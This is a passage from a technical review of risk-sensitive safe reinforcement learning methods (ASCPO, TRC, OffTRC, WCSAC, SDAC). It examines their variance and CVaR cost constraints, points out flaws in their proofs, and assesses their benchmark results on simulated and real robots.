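Because variance has squared units, the meaning of k also depends on the unit of cost. A standard deviation of 0.1 metres gives a variance of 0.01, a margin of 7 centimetres and a confidence of 33%. In centimetres, the same standard deviation is 10, which gives a variance of 100, a margin of 7 metres and a confidence of 99.98%. If the margin were a multiple of the standard deviation instead, the choice of unit would make no difference, because standard deviation scales with the cost.

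Another weakness of both versions is that a safer policy can get a worse value. Suppose a robot's highest cost is 1 if it touches a pillar and 0 otherwise. If it touches a pillar in every episode, the variance is zero and ASCPO's constrained quantity is 1. If it does so in only 20% of episodes, the quantity is 0.2 + 7 × 0.16 = 1.32. With k = 7, any contact rate above one in seven but below 100% gives a higher value than contact in every episode. An algorithm that lowered this quantity from a starting contact rate of 80% would at first increase the rate. CVaR avoids this problem because it cannot rise when costs fall.

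### Variance within and between starting states

ASCPO predicts the variance of a new policy's highest cost by dividing it into two parts. The within-start part is the variance among episodes that begin in the same state, averaged over all starting states. These episodes can turn out differently because both the policy and the environment involve chance. The between-start part is the variance of the expected highest cost across starting states, some of which are more dangerous than others.

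Suppose half of all episodes start on an open floor, where the highest cost is always 0. The other half start in a cluttered corner, where the highest cost is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The variance is 0 on the open floor and 1 in the corner, so the within-start part is 0.5. The expected highest costs are 0 and 1, so the between-start part is 0.25. The total is 0.75, which equals the variance over all episodes.

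For the within-start part, ASCPO breaks the variance of the whole episode into one-step variances, added up along the robot's likely path. Each one-step variance comes from the random choice of action and the random next state. A new policy can change the sum by altering the variance at a given state or by taking the robot to different states. The surrogate starts from the old policy's within-start variance and adds an allowance for each of these changes.

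The between-start part equals the average of the squared expected cost over starting states, minus the square of the overall mean. The surrogate combines the largest plausible value of that average with the smallest plausible value of the overall mean. Both values depend on how much the expected costs could change, which ASCPO estimates from the old policy's advantages plus an error term that grows with the KL divergence.

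The full constraint adds k times the sum of these two surrogates to SCPO's bound on the mean. Theorem 1 for ASCPO states that any policy satisfying this constraint keeps its highest cost within w with the stated confidence.

### Problems in the proofs

APO's allowance for reaching different states is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so it is zero when the policy does not change. In the latest version of ASCPO's proof, the corresponding allowance is a constant, equal to twice the largest one-step variance at any state for each remaining step, even if the old and new policies are identical.

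This makes the surrogate at least three times the true within-start variance at the current policy, and usually much more, because the true value averages the one-step variances over likely states while the allowance uses the worst state's variance at every step. If that variance is 0.01, the allowance over 1,000 steps is 2 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 20, and multiplying by k = 7 adds 140 to the constrained quantity.

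An overestimate is still a valid upper bound, so it does not by itself invalidate Theorem 1. It does undermine Theorem 2, which states that an update never reduces average reward, because that argument works only if keeping the current policy is an option. Under ASCPO's surrogate, the current policy can appear to violate a limit that it meets, and the best policy that satisfies the surrogate may then earn less reward than the current one.

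The second problem does affect Theorem 1. The proof begins with discounted sums and then lets the discount factor γ approach 1, because a maximum is equal to an undiscounted sum of increments. In the between-start surrogate, the error term is

2ε · KL · (γ − γᴴ) / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest advantage in absolute value and KL is the largest divergence at any state. For H = 1,000, the fraction is about 9,900 at γ = 0.99 and 9.5 million at γ = 0.9999. It grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The proof justifies taking the limit by treating the whole bound as a polynomial in γ, which would stay finite at γ = 1, but an expression divided by (1 − γ)² need not.

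The proof has ε · H(1 − H) · KL in place of the diverging term. Applying L'Hôpital's rule twice gives this formula, but the rule's conditions hold only the first time. The term should enlarge the bound to cover possible errors, but it is negative for any episode longer than one step, so it reduces the bound, possibly below the true variance.

The mistake can be fixed, but the corrected bound is too loose to be useful in practice. Summing the possible errors over the steps without discounting gives ε · H(H − 1) · KL for the between-start part, which is the printed term with its sign reversed. The within-start part needs a term up to about twice as large. With ε = 0.01, KL = 0.02 and H = 1,000, the error term is about 200, in a task where the highest cost may never exceed 1.

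The proofs for ASCPO and APO share a smaller gap. When a policy changes, the advantage A of an outcome changes by some amount K, and the variance depends on the product of A and K. The bound replaces this product with A times the largest possible size of K, which is too small when A and K are both negative. For example, if two equally likely outcomes have advantages of 1 and −1, and later changes in the policy turn these into 1.1 and −1.1, the one-step variance rises from 1 to 1.21, but the formula allows for a rise of only 0.01. Other terms in the bounds may be large enough to cover the difference, but the proofs do not show that they are. ASCPO also takes its bound on the mean from SCPO, including the gap in that proof.

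### What the code computes

The implementation departs from these bounds in several places. The code tunes one factor in the variance surrogate, which comes from the distribution of starting states and equals 1 in theory. It also uses a fixed, tuned number for the largest change K, because the designers found estimates of K too unstable. It takes an average where the theory calls for a maximum over all states. APO makes the same changes, and in tests on Riverraid and a task where a four-legged robot pushes a ball, a fixed K led to higher final rewards than an estimated one.

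An average over states is not an upper bound on what happens at the worst one, so Theorem 1 does not apply to the trained policies. Even so, the code still has a sensible effect. Once K is a fixed positive number, lowering the within-start surrogate near the current policy amounts to lowering the average of

(A + K)²

where A is the cost advantage of each outcome. With K = 0.5, an outcome that costs 1 more than expected contributes 2.25, while one that costs 1 less contributes 0.25. ASCPO's update therefore steers the policy away from actions with a chance of unusually high cost, and treats unexpectedly low cost much more leniently. A true variance would penalize both equally.

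The constant allowance that weakens Theorem 2 does not affect these updates. It does not depend on the new policy, so it drops out when the algorithm computes the update direction, and it cancels in the line search, which compares only differences. The pseudocode also leaves it out when checking how far the current policy is from the limit.

That check also has a fault, because the printed formula omits k. It adds the mean of M, the mean of M² and SCPO's margin for error. In the earlier example with costs of 0 and 0.2, ignoring the margin, this gives 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.12 instead of the intended 0.17. With a limit of 0.15, the algorithm would treat a violated constraint as satisfied. The fault matters less when the limit is zero, as in all of ASCPO's main experiments, because any cost then puts the printed quantity above the limit.

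ASCPO keeps SCPO's sub-sampling of zero targets and adds a "monotonic-descent" term to the critic's training. The extra term penalizes the critic whenever its prediction for one step is higher than its prediction for the step before:

extra loss = a weight × the sum of max(0, next prediction − current prediction)²

This can penalize correct predictions, because the expected sum of future increments can rise even though the actual sum never does. For example, the expected sum may be 0.1 for a robot on an open floor and 0.5 once the robot turns into a narrow passage. A good critic should raise its prediction at that moment, but the extra term penalizes the increase. In tests on four task suites, however, costs fell to near zero faster with the extra term, and cost rates were lower. The benefit of more regular predictions may have outweighed the bias.

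### Results on 19 robot tasks

The experiments compared ASCPO with 11 other methods on 19 suites from GUARD, a benchmark of simulated robots. Seven robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, pillars or "ghosts", which are moving obstacles. The other methods included TRPO, CPO, SCPO, several Lagrangian methods, two safety-layer methods and two that limit CVaR. Each robot trained for six million steps, and each result is an average of two training runs.

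The cost limit was 0 throughout, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. At that limit, a policy must avoid cost in every episode, so the variance of its highest cost is also zero. Exactly the same policies therefore satisfy the constraints of ASCPO, SCPO and CPO, and any difference in results must come from how the methods approach the limit. The experiments do not test whether ASCPO can keep, say, 98% of episodes below a positive limit, which is the subject of its theorem.

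The table gives the average total cost per episode at the end of training for eight of the suites.

| Suite | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SCPO | ASCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.622 | 0.453 | 0.196 | 0.092 | 0.041 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 2.358 | 0.596 | 0.845 | 3.256 | 0.434 |
| Point, 8 ghosts | 0.511 | 0.460 | 0.165 | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.089 | 0.000 |
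| Swimmer, 8 hazards | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.811 | 1.009 | 0.763 |
| Drone, 8 hazards | 0.231 | 0.195 | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.013 |
| Ant, 8 hazards | 0.404 | 0.364 | 0.328 | 0.298 | 0.201 |
| Walker, 8 hazards | 0.422 | 0.323 | 0.322 | 0.276 | 0.194 |

ASCPO had the lowest episode cost in 16 of the 19 suites, including two ties, and its rewards were similar to those of the other methods. With one hazard, the point robot's reward was 2.34 under ASCPO but only 1.26 under SCPO, which avoided cost largely by sacrificing task performance. With four or eight pillars, TRPO-FAC, a Lagrangian method with a separate weight for each state, had lower costs than ASCPO. With the swimmer among eight hazards, ASCPO barely improved on TRPO.

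ASCPO had the lowest cost rate, or tied for the lowest, in 12 suites. PCPO, a variant of CPO that takes a step to increase reward and then moves the policy back toward the cost limit, had a lower rate than ASCPO with the drone among eight hazards (0.0001 compared with 0.0003). But PCPO earned about half as much reward as ASCPO, and its final episode cost was nearly 18 times as high.

TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost rate than ASCPO with the robot arm and the humanoid (0.0064 compared with 0.0075). The designers attribute its low rates to slow learning early in training, when robots took longer to reach the goal and the same cost was spread over more steps. This is plausible because longer episodes lower a per-step average, but TRPO-Lagrangian's final episode cost was also close to ASCPO's in these suites (0.30 compared with 0.27).

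The results for the arm and the humanoid need checking. Their published figures are identical in 33 of 36 entries, which is hardly possible for two such different machines, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

The designers summarize all 19 suites with a combined score, on which ASCPO has a very large lead. The score is the average of three ratios:

- the method's reward divided by TRPO's reward
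- TRPO's episode cost divided by the method's episode cost
- TRPO's cost rate divided by the method's cost rate

Two of the ratios have the method's cost in the denominator, so they grow without limit as that cost approaches zero. ASCPO scores about 1.6 with the walker, where it cut the episode cost by more than half, but above 600 with the swimmer and one hazard, where its episode cost was below 0.00005. That suite alone would add more than 30 to ASCPO's average over all 19 suites, so the average reflects one or two nearly perfect results far more than typical performance.

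In these experiments, SCPO had a higher episode cost than unconstrained TRPO for the point robot among eight pillars and for the swimmer among eight hazards, although Zhao and colleagues had reported that SCPO significantly outperformed existing methods. Each result comes from two runs, so ASCPO's advantage over SCPO is uncertain wherever the gap is small.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the variance term. Setting k to 0 in ASCPO and leaving the rest unchanged would do so, but the paper reports no such test, so some of the improvement over SCPO could come from the monotonic-descent loss.

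The best evidence about rare bad episodes comes from running the trained policies many times. On four suites, the designers gathered 30,000 steps from each of three random seeds, and ASCPO had the lowest average episode cost and well-controlled maximum costs. For the swimmer with one hazard, they ran 50 episodes from each of five starting states and reported that the highest episode cost stayed within the threshold of 0. If none of those 250 episodes had any cost, the true rate of costly episodes from these starting states is probably below 1.2%, at 95% confidence. This gives a much stronger guarantee than the formula with k and ψ, but only for one trained policy and five starting states.

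ASCPO used less than 1% more memory and computing time than the simpler methods. PASCPO, a PPO version of ASCPO, drops the constrained update and subtracts the mean-plus-variance quantity, multiplied by a Lagrangian weight, from the reward. On four tasks, it had lower costs than a tuned Lagrangian version of PPO. It was also more efficient to run than ASCPO, but performed somewhat worse.

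## CVaR limits computed from a mean and a variance

CPO's critic predicts the average cost return, but two policies with the same average can have very different CVaRs. Kim and Oh's Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk (TRC) estimates CVaR by treating the cost return C as normally distributed. The mean and variance determine a normal distribution, so TRC can compute CVaR from predictions of these two values and limit it in an update much like CPO's.

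If C is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

CVaR(C) = μ + zσ, where z = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

Here Φ⁻¹(α) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability α, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that value. For α = 0.02, Φ⁻¹(α) is about −2.05 and φ is 0.0484, so z = 0.0484/0.02 = 2.42. The average cost of the worst 2% of episodes is then 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. At α = 1, z is zero and the limit equals CPO's.

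### The square value function

The variance of C equals E[C²] − μ², so TRC trains a second critic to predict squares. Its square value function is the expected squared cost return from a state s:

S(s) = E[C² | s₀ = s]

The cost return from s is the cost c of the current step plus γ times the cost return C′ from the next state s′. Squaring this sum gives c² + 2γcC′ + γ²C′², and therefore

S(s) = E[c² + 2γc · V(s′) + γ²S(s′)]

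where V is the ordinary cost critic's prediction. Suppose a step costs 1, and the next state has an expected further cost of 2 and an expected squared cost of 5. Without discounting, the targets are 1 + 2 = 3 for V and 1 + 4 + 5 = 10 for S. The variance is 10 − 9 = 1, the same as at the next state (5 − 4), because the current step's cost was certain.

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) had already used this kind of critic to predict the mean and variance of rewards. TRC applies the idea to a cost limit inside a trust region.

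### From the formula to an update

TRC has to predict both quantities for a policy that it has not yet run. For the mean it uses CPO's surrogate Lᶜ, and for the square it uses

Lˢ(π) = E[C² under πₖ] + E[Aˢ(s, a)] / (1 − γ²)

where Aˢ is the amount by which an action raises the expected squared cost return. The average weights the state at step t by γ²ᵗ instead of γᵗ, because squaring the return also squares the discount. The update is

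πₖ₊₁ = the policy π that maximizes L(π), subject to Lᶜ(π) + z√(Lˢ(π) − Lᶜ(π)²) ≤ ℓ and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

Kim and Oh derive this constraint from an upper bound. Their Theorem 1 bounds the new policy's E[C²] above by Lˢ plus an error term proportional to the largest total variation between the two policies at any state. Theorem 2 combines this with CPO's bound on the mean to bound μ + zσ similarly. They then drop the error term, which would force very small steps, and rely on the trust region to keep it small. The remaining expression is differentiable, so TRC can linearize it and solve for the update as CPO does. TRC's recovery step lowers the estimated CVaR instead of the expected cost.

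Theorem 2 therefore limits how far the next policy can exceed the cost limit, but does not guarantee that the policy meets it. The bound on the excess is the deleted term, which nobody can compute in advance because it depends on the new policy's σ. That term also involves dividing by σ, so it can become very large for a policy whose costs hardly vary.

### The effect of earlier costs

A more serious problem is that Lˢ leaves out costs from earlier in the episode. An extra cost of 1 raises the square of the total by 1 if the total was 0, but by 11 if it was 5. Lˢ includes only the effect on the squared cost from the current step onward, so it does not capture this difference.

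Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of incurring a cost of 1 at each step, independent of earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, its cost return has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. If a new policy raises the chance to 1.1%, the mean becomes 1.10 and the standard deviation 0.74. The surrogates predict the mean correctly but give a standard deviation of 0.66. At α = 0.125, TRC's estimate of μ + zσ would rise by 0.03, but the true value rises by 0.16. At α = 0.02, the estimate would fall slightly, but the true value rises by 0.18.

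A smaller trust region does not solve this, because the error shrinks only in proportion to the policy change and so stays just as large relative to the predicted change. CPO's error shrinks with the square of the policy change, so it becomes negligible relative to the prediction as the steps get smaller. TRC re-estimates μ and σ from each batch and can detect a violation afterwards, but its recovery step uses the same surrogate. Adding the cost so far to the state, as SCPO does with the highest cost so far, would let the critic's estimates depend on it.

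Theorem 1 includes an allowance for this error, but the allowance can be too small because it depends on the old policy's expected cost, which is almost zero if that policy rarely takes a costly action. If the robot's chance of a cost rises from almost zero to 1% per step, the new E[C²] is about 1.50, which exceeds the theorem's upper bound of 1.00. The proof would need to use the largest expected cost after any action, including actions that the old policy avoids.

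### Reusing old data

TRC discards its data after each update. Kim and Oh (2023) developed its successor, OffTRC, in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*. OffTRC stores recent steps in a replay buffer. For each update, it collects 1,000 new steps and samples 5,000 from a buffer that holds 50,000. In the two locomotion tasks and the task with a four-legged robot, it instead samples 20,000 from a buffer that holds 100,000.

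The stored actions come from older policies, so the surrogates weight each advantage by

π(a | s) / β(a | s)

where β is the policy that took the action. If the new policy is twice as likely to take it, the action counts double. The starting values of the mean and the square still come from the 1,000 new steps. This weighting corrects for differences in actions, but the states remain those that the older policies visited.

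OffTRC therefore shrinks its trust region as the current policy moves away from the buffer. If K is the KL divergence between the buffer's policies and the current one, the permitted step is

δ + K/2 − √(K(δ + K/4))

With δ = 0.001, the full 0.001 is available at K = 0, but only 0.0004 at K = 0.001 and 0.00008 at K = 0.01. The formula comes from an error bound that multiplies the new policy's distance from the current policy by its distance from the buffer.

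However, the proof of this bound for C² omits the effect of earlier costs. In the example of the robot whose chance of a cost rises from 1% to 1.1%, the bound allows an error of about 0.015 in E[C²], but the actual error is about 0.11.

### The same formula with a Lagrangian weight

*Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic* (WCSAC; Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) uses the normal formula without a trust region. It builds on soft actor-critic, which learns from a replay buffer and encourages some randomness in the policy's actions. WCSAC's critic predicts the mean μ and variance σ² of the further cost for each state and action. The policy maximizes predicted reward minus a weight times (μ + zσ), and WCSAC adjusts the weight by comparing the estimated CVaR with the limit.

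The "worst case" in the name means the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, not the worst possible outcome. At α = 0.5, for example, it is the average of the worse half of outcomes.

WCSAC also averages its CVaR estimates over stored states when it adjusts the weight, which can hide differences between states. Suppose half of all episodes start in a state where the cost is always 0, and the other half in a state where it is always 20. The cost has no variance in either state, so the CVaR estimates are 0 and 20, and their average is 10. The true CVaR at α = 0.5 is 20. TRC avoids this error because its variance covers all starting states together.

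The weight can become too high or too low. Kim and Oh argue that large violations early in training raise it and make the policy far too cautious. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) argues that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too weak to prevent violations.

### Results in simulation and on a robot

Kim and Oh ran their main tests of TRC in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A robot had to reach a series of goals among eight randomly placed hazards. They set α = 0.125 and a limit equivalent to 25 violations per 1,000 steps, and trained each method with five random seeds. They ran CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian with three limits and kept the best result. The score is the total reward divided by one plus the number of violations. The table gives violations per 1,000 steps, with the estimated CVaR in brackets.

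| Method | Score, point robot | Violations, point robot | Score, car | Violations, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.9 | 3 (17) | 15.6 | 2 (16) |
| CPO | 8.3 | 20 (58) | 12.9 | 11 (41) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 6.1 | 22 (60) | 4.2 | 23 (102) |
| WCSAC | −0.2 | 16 (167) | 5.6 | 3 (67) |

TRC also scored highest with a four-legged robot, narrowly beating WCSAC by 11.1 to 10.5. Two other CVaR methods, PG-CVaR and CPPO, scored zero or less with both the point robot and the car. They estimate CVaR from sampled episodes, and Kim and Oh blame the noise in those estimates for their unstable training.

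The bracketed figures were calculated with the formula for a normal distribution, not measured from the worst episodes. Some are impossibly high, because violations cannot be negative and the worst 12.5% of episodes can therefore average at most eight times the overall mean. For WCSAC with the car, that bound is 28 after allowing for rounding, but the formula gives 67. For TRC with the car, the bound is 20, so the average over the worst 12.5% of episodes was below 25 whatever the distribution. For the other two robots, the figures are not enough to tell whether it was below 25.

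Kim and Oh then trained policies in simulation for a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and ran each for ten episodes in a real room with obstacles. With TRC, the robot never hit an obstacle and earned a reward of 12.5. With CPO, it failed in four episodes and earned 3.2, and with WCSAC, it had no failures but earned −0.6. A policy that doesn't fail in ten episodes could still have a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The reported average improvement over the next-best method is 1.93 times, but it drops to 1.27 times without the Jackal test.

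OffTRC had higher scores and fewer total violations than the earlier methods in two locomotion tasks, three navigation tasks and the Jackal simulation, again with five seeds. Its violations also fell sooner. A version of TRC that treated stored data as new had more violations, which supports using the reweighted surrogates. In the point-robot task, sampling 10,000 steps from the buffer instead of 2,000 cut total violations during training from about 85,000 to 28,000, but reward fell from 17.1 to 14.6.

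Much of this improvement came from reusing data rather than from the CVaR limit. OffCPO, which is OffTRC with α = 1, scored about the same overall and higher on the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot. OffTRC had fewer total violations than OffCPO on the half-cheetah, point robot and car, but about the same number on the walker and the four-legged robot.

Yang and colleagues measured the tails of WCSAC's cost distribution directly. They trained a point robot to avoid one fixed hazard with a cost limit of 15, using three seeds, and then ran each trained policy for 100 episodes.

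| Method | Average cost | Average of worst 10% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| Lagrangian soft actor-critic | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

Only WCSAC with α = 0.1 kept the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes within the limit, and it gave up a lot of reward. Those episodes averaged a cost of 14.3, which contributes about 1.4 to the mean over all episodes. The overall mean was also 1.4, so nearly all of the cost fell in the worst 10%. WCSAC therefore met the limit even though its assumption that costs are normally distributed was badly wrong.

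### When the normal assumption fails

A sum of many small, mostly independent costs, such as electricity use over a long delivery route, is often close to normal. But this depends more on the number of steps with a nonzero cost than on the total number of steps. With γ = 0.99, discounting means that even an endless episode averages out only about as much as 199 equally weighted steps. If only 1% of steps have a cost, about two of those 199 do, which is too few for the sum to be close to normal.

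The normal formula can be far off. Delivery robot B has a total cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 9.95. At α = 0.01, the formula gives a CVaR of 27.5, but the true value is 100. At α = 0.125, it overestimates the CVaR, giving 17.4 when the true value is 8. Relying on the formula can therefore lead to accepting a dangerous policy or rejecting an acceptable one, depending on α.

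A larger multiplier on the standard deviation, √((1 − α)/α), would make the limit safe for any distribution, because CVaR is never more than that many standard deviations above the mean. B reaches this maximum at α = 0.01.

| α | Multiplier for a normal distribution | Multiplier for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 1.65 | 2.65 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 7.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 9.95 |

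With either multiplier, a safer policy can still get a worse value, as it can under ASCPO's limit.

In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption that total cost is normally distributed, using a game in which a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions with independent costs, so the total is nearly normal. In the other, spies who have gathered too little information after five missions must retire, which splits the totals into two groups. With α = 0.1, the critic that assumed a normal distribution met the limit in the first version but not in the second. A critic that learned the whole distribution met it in both.

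They found a similar pattern in Safety Gym with ten seeds and a limit of 25 on the average cost of the worse half of episodes. With the normal critic, that average was 38.3 in a navigation task and 63.0 in a harder button-pressing task, compared with 22.6 and 20.1 for the other critic. The assumption about shape cannot explain the whole gap, because the normal critic still exceeded the limit at α = 1, where the formula uses only the mean. Its average costs there were 40.4 and 65.0. In both tasks its safety weight soon settled at a low value while costs were still too high, which fits the concern about a critic that underestimates cost.

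Concentrated costs also occur with other methods. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran policies trained with CPO on a navigation task with a cost limit of 25. The average cost was 19, but the worst 10% of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three-quarters of all cost.

The main defence of the normal formula is speed. Tang and colleagues needed a CVaR estimate for every state and action at every update, and considered sampling far too slow. Kim and Oh give the same reason for TRC. Tang and colleagues' driving results suggest that the formula can make a policy more cautious even when the main danger is a rare collision. In left turns through faster or denser traffic than in training, a policy with α = 0.02 had no collisions, while one with α = 1 collided in 15% to 26% of trials. In merging, the α = 0.02 policy avoided nearly all collisions, but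 mostly by not merging. It completed the manoeuvre in only 1% to 7% of trials.

Kim and colleagues later described TRC's limit as a "mean-std" constraint and defined it without assuming a normal distribution. Under that description, TRC limits the mean plus some number of standard deviations, and α only sets that number. A designer who needs the average of the worst 2% of episodes to stay below ℓ would still have to run the trained policy to check that it does.

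## Learning the distribution of cost

A distributional critic predicts the full distribution of cost returns, so an algorithm can estimate the tail from that prediction instead of assuming the returns are normally distributed. Most of the methods below use a quantile critic.

### Atoms and the quantile loss

A quantile critic predicts a list of N cost returns, called atoms, instead of one average. Each atom stands for an equal share of the episodes that could follow a given state and action. Suppose a critic with ten atoms makes this prediction for a robot about to cross a warehouse:

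0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 12, 26

The mean is 5. CVaR at α = 0.2 is the average of the worst two atoms, (12 + 26)/2 = 19. If αN is not a whole number, one atom counts in part, so at α = 0.25 the result is (26 + 12 + 2.5)/2.5 = 16.2. The atoms have a standard deviation of 7.8, which allows a comparison with the normal formula:

| α | CVaR from the atoms | CVaR from the normal formula |
|---|---|---|
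| 0.5 | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| 0.2 | 19.0 | 15.9 |
| 0.1 | 26.0 | 18.7 |

If episodes can begin in several states, the algorithm has to pool the atoms of all those states before it takes the tail. Averaging a separate CVaR for each state would repeat WCSAC's error.

During training, atom number m aims at the quantile level τ = (m − ½)/N, so ten atoms aim at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. For a target y and an atom q, the quantile regression loss is

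τ · (y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − τ) · (q − y) otherwise.

A target 1 above the top atom adds 0.95 to the loss, while a target 1 below it adds only 0.05. One target above therefore balances 19 below, so training moves the atom until 5% of the targets exceed it.

The targets come from the distributional Bellman update, which multiplies each atom at the next state by γ and adds the cost of the current step. If the step has cost 1, γ is 0.9 and the next state has the ten atoms above, the targets range from 1 to 24.4. When an action can lead to several next states, the loss combines their targets.

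Even a perfectly trained quantile critic can miss a rare, large cost. With N atoms, the top atom estimates the quantile at level 1 − 1/(2N), so a cost that occurs in fewer than 1 in 2N episodes leaves every atom unchanged. Delivery robot B has a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes, so its critic would need more than 50 atoms to represent that cost. A critic with 25 atoms would put all of them at 0, so its estimate of the mean would also be 0.

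The loss can build up over an episode. Suppose each of 100 steps carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that costs 100 and ends the episode. About 9.5% of episodes then end in a crash. But 99.9% of the targets at the last step are 0, so all 25 atoms there are 0. The targets at the previous step come from those atoms, so its atoms are 0 too, and the same holds for every earlier step back to the first.

### Longer targets in SDAC

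Kim and colleagues use two quantile critics with 25 atoms each in their safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC), and train them on targets that look further ahead. An n-step target adds up the costs observed over n steps and uses the critic's atoms only for the remainder:

cₜ + γcₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹cₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · (atoms at step t + n)

With n = 1, the target depends heavily on the critic, so it is biased by the critic's errors, which carry over from state to state. With a large n, it depends mostly on what happened in one episode, so it varies a lot between episodes. SDAC combines the targets for every n, with weights proportional to λⁿ⁻¹, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Since some of the data come from older policies, it also reweights them by action probabilities, as OffTRC does.

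A separate loss for every n would take a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues show that the weighted sum of these losses equals the loss for one merged distribution, which they call the TD(λ) target distribution. SDAC builds it backwards from the end of the stored data. It takes the merged target for step t + 1, multiplies it by γ and adds cₜ. Then it pools the result with the one-step target for step t, sorts the pooled atoms by size and keeps 50 evenly spaced quantiles so that the list doesn't grow at every step.

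In the crash example, SDAC sets λ = 0.97, so the average target covers about 33 steps. About 3% of the targets then include a crash, just above the 2% needed to raise the top atom.

Repeated updates of this kind converge to the true distribution of the return (Theorem 3.2). The proof assumes finite sets of states, actions and rewards, and the result applies to a quantile critic only if it has infinitely many atoms. In a two-state test problem, the distance between the predicted and true distributions after 25 rounds was 2.84 for λ = 0, 0.92 for λ = 0.9 and 1.11 for λ = 1. The distance varied most between rounds for λ = 1. In a navigation task, a higher λ led to fewer violations but also less reward.

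### What SDAC limits

SDAC averages the atoms to get a mean and averages their squares to get a variance. It then limits μ + zσ, with the same z as TRC, instead of reading CVaR off the atoms. For the ten atoms above at α = 0.2, it would compare 15.9 with the limit rather than 19. The limit still has the Gaussian form, even though the critic makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. SDAC also keeps TRC's surrogate for the squared cost, which leaves out the effect of earlier costs.

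Kim and colleagues probably made this choice because TRC had already supplied surrogates for a mean and a square, but not for an average of the worst episodes. They acknowledge that their limit is not a coherent risk measure and may reduce uncertainty rather than risk. They considered a true CVaR limit with a trial threshold η, but earlier experiments had shown that adjusting η could destabilize training.

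### Meeting several limits at once

A walking robot may have to keep its body level, stay at a certain height and place its feet at the right times. Early in training it often breaks all three limits, and no policy in the trust region meets them. A simple recovery step lowers the cost for one violated limit, which may raise another cost. SDAC's gradient integration accounts for all the limits together.

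Let Fᵢ be the limited quantity for limit i and gᵢ its gradient, the direction in which changing the policy's weights raises Fᵢ fastest. H is the matrix for which ½xᵀHx approximates the KL divergence caused by a change x in the weights. SDAC solves the quadratic program

minimize ½xᵀHx subject to gᵢ · x + bᵢ ≤ 0 for every i,

where bᵢ = min( √(2δ · gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ), Fᵢ − ℓᵢ + ζ ).

The solution is the smallest change that lowers every violated quantity by the required amount bᵢ. For a limit the policy already meets by a margin, bᵢ is negative and the quantity may rise a little. The slack ζ makes SDAC aim slightly below each limit. The square root is the largest reduction that a step aimed only at limit i could achieve within the trust region. Capping bᵢ at this value prevents a cost with large units from dominating the update. If the solution still lies outside the trust region, SDAC shortens it.

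For example, suppose a policy has two weights, H is the identity matrix and the trust region allows a step of length 1. Two badly violated limits have the gradients (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), so each bᵢ is 1. The solution is (−1, −2), which SDAC shortens to (−0.45, −0.89). This lowers both quantities by 0.45. A step aimed only at the first limit would lower that quantity by 1 but raise the other by 0.6.

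Theorem 3.1 states that gradient integration meets all the limits after a finite number of updates if the trust region is small enough. It requires that

- each Fᵢ is a differentiable and convex function of the policy's weights
- the gradients do not change too abruptly
- the eigenvalues of H stay above some positive number
- at least one policy meets every limit with slack ζ.

Convexity means that, at any point on the straight line between two settings of the weights, Fᵢ is no higher than the linear interpolation between its values at the two ends. This rules out points where the gradient is zero but the policy still breaks the limit, and it guarantees that the quadratic program has a solution. Neural policies do not meet this condition. For instance, if two violated limits have exactly opposite gradients, no step reduces both violations and the program has no solution.

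SDAC's networks also violate the condition on H. They use rectified linear units, so doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the policy unchanged. This change produces no KL divergence, so H has an eigenvalue of zero.

Even when its conditions hold, the theorem covers only recovery, and a later update for reward can break a limit again. The theorem also assumes exact values of Fᵢ. Kim and colleagues argue intuitively that gradient integration recovers faster than handling one limit at a time, but they say they cannot prove it.

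### How SDAC performed

The tests with several limits used two four-legged robots, Mini-Cheetah and Laikago, and the two-legged Cassie. Each robot had to follow speed commands under limits on body angle, body height and foot timing. The tests compared SDAC with CPO, OffTRC and a version of WCSAC with a distributional critic, and each method trained with five random seeds. SDAC earned the most reward and had the fewest violations with all three robots. On average, the next-best method needed 1.93 times as many steps as SDAC to meet all the limits.

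Kim and colleagues set α = 1 in these tests, which limits only expected costs, so that figure gives no evidence about tail risk. It mainly supports gradient integration, as does a direct comparison in which SDAC met the limits sooner than a version that handled them one by one.

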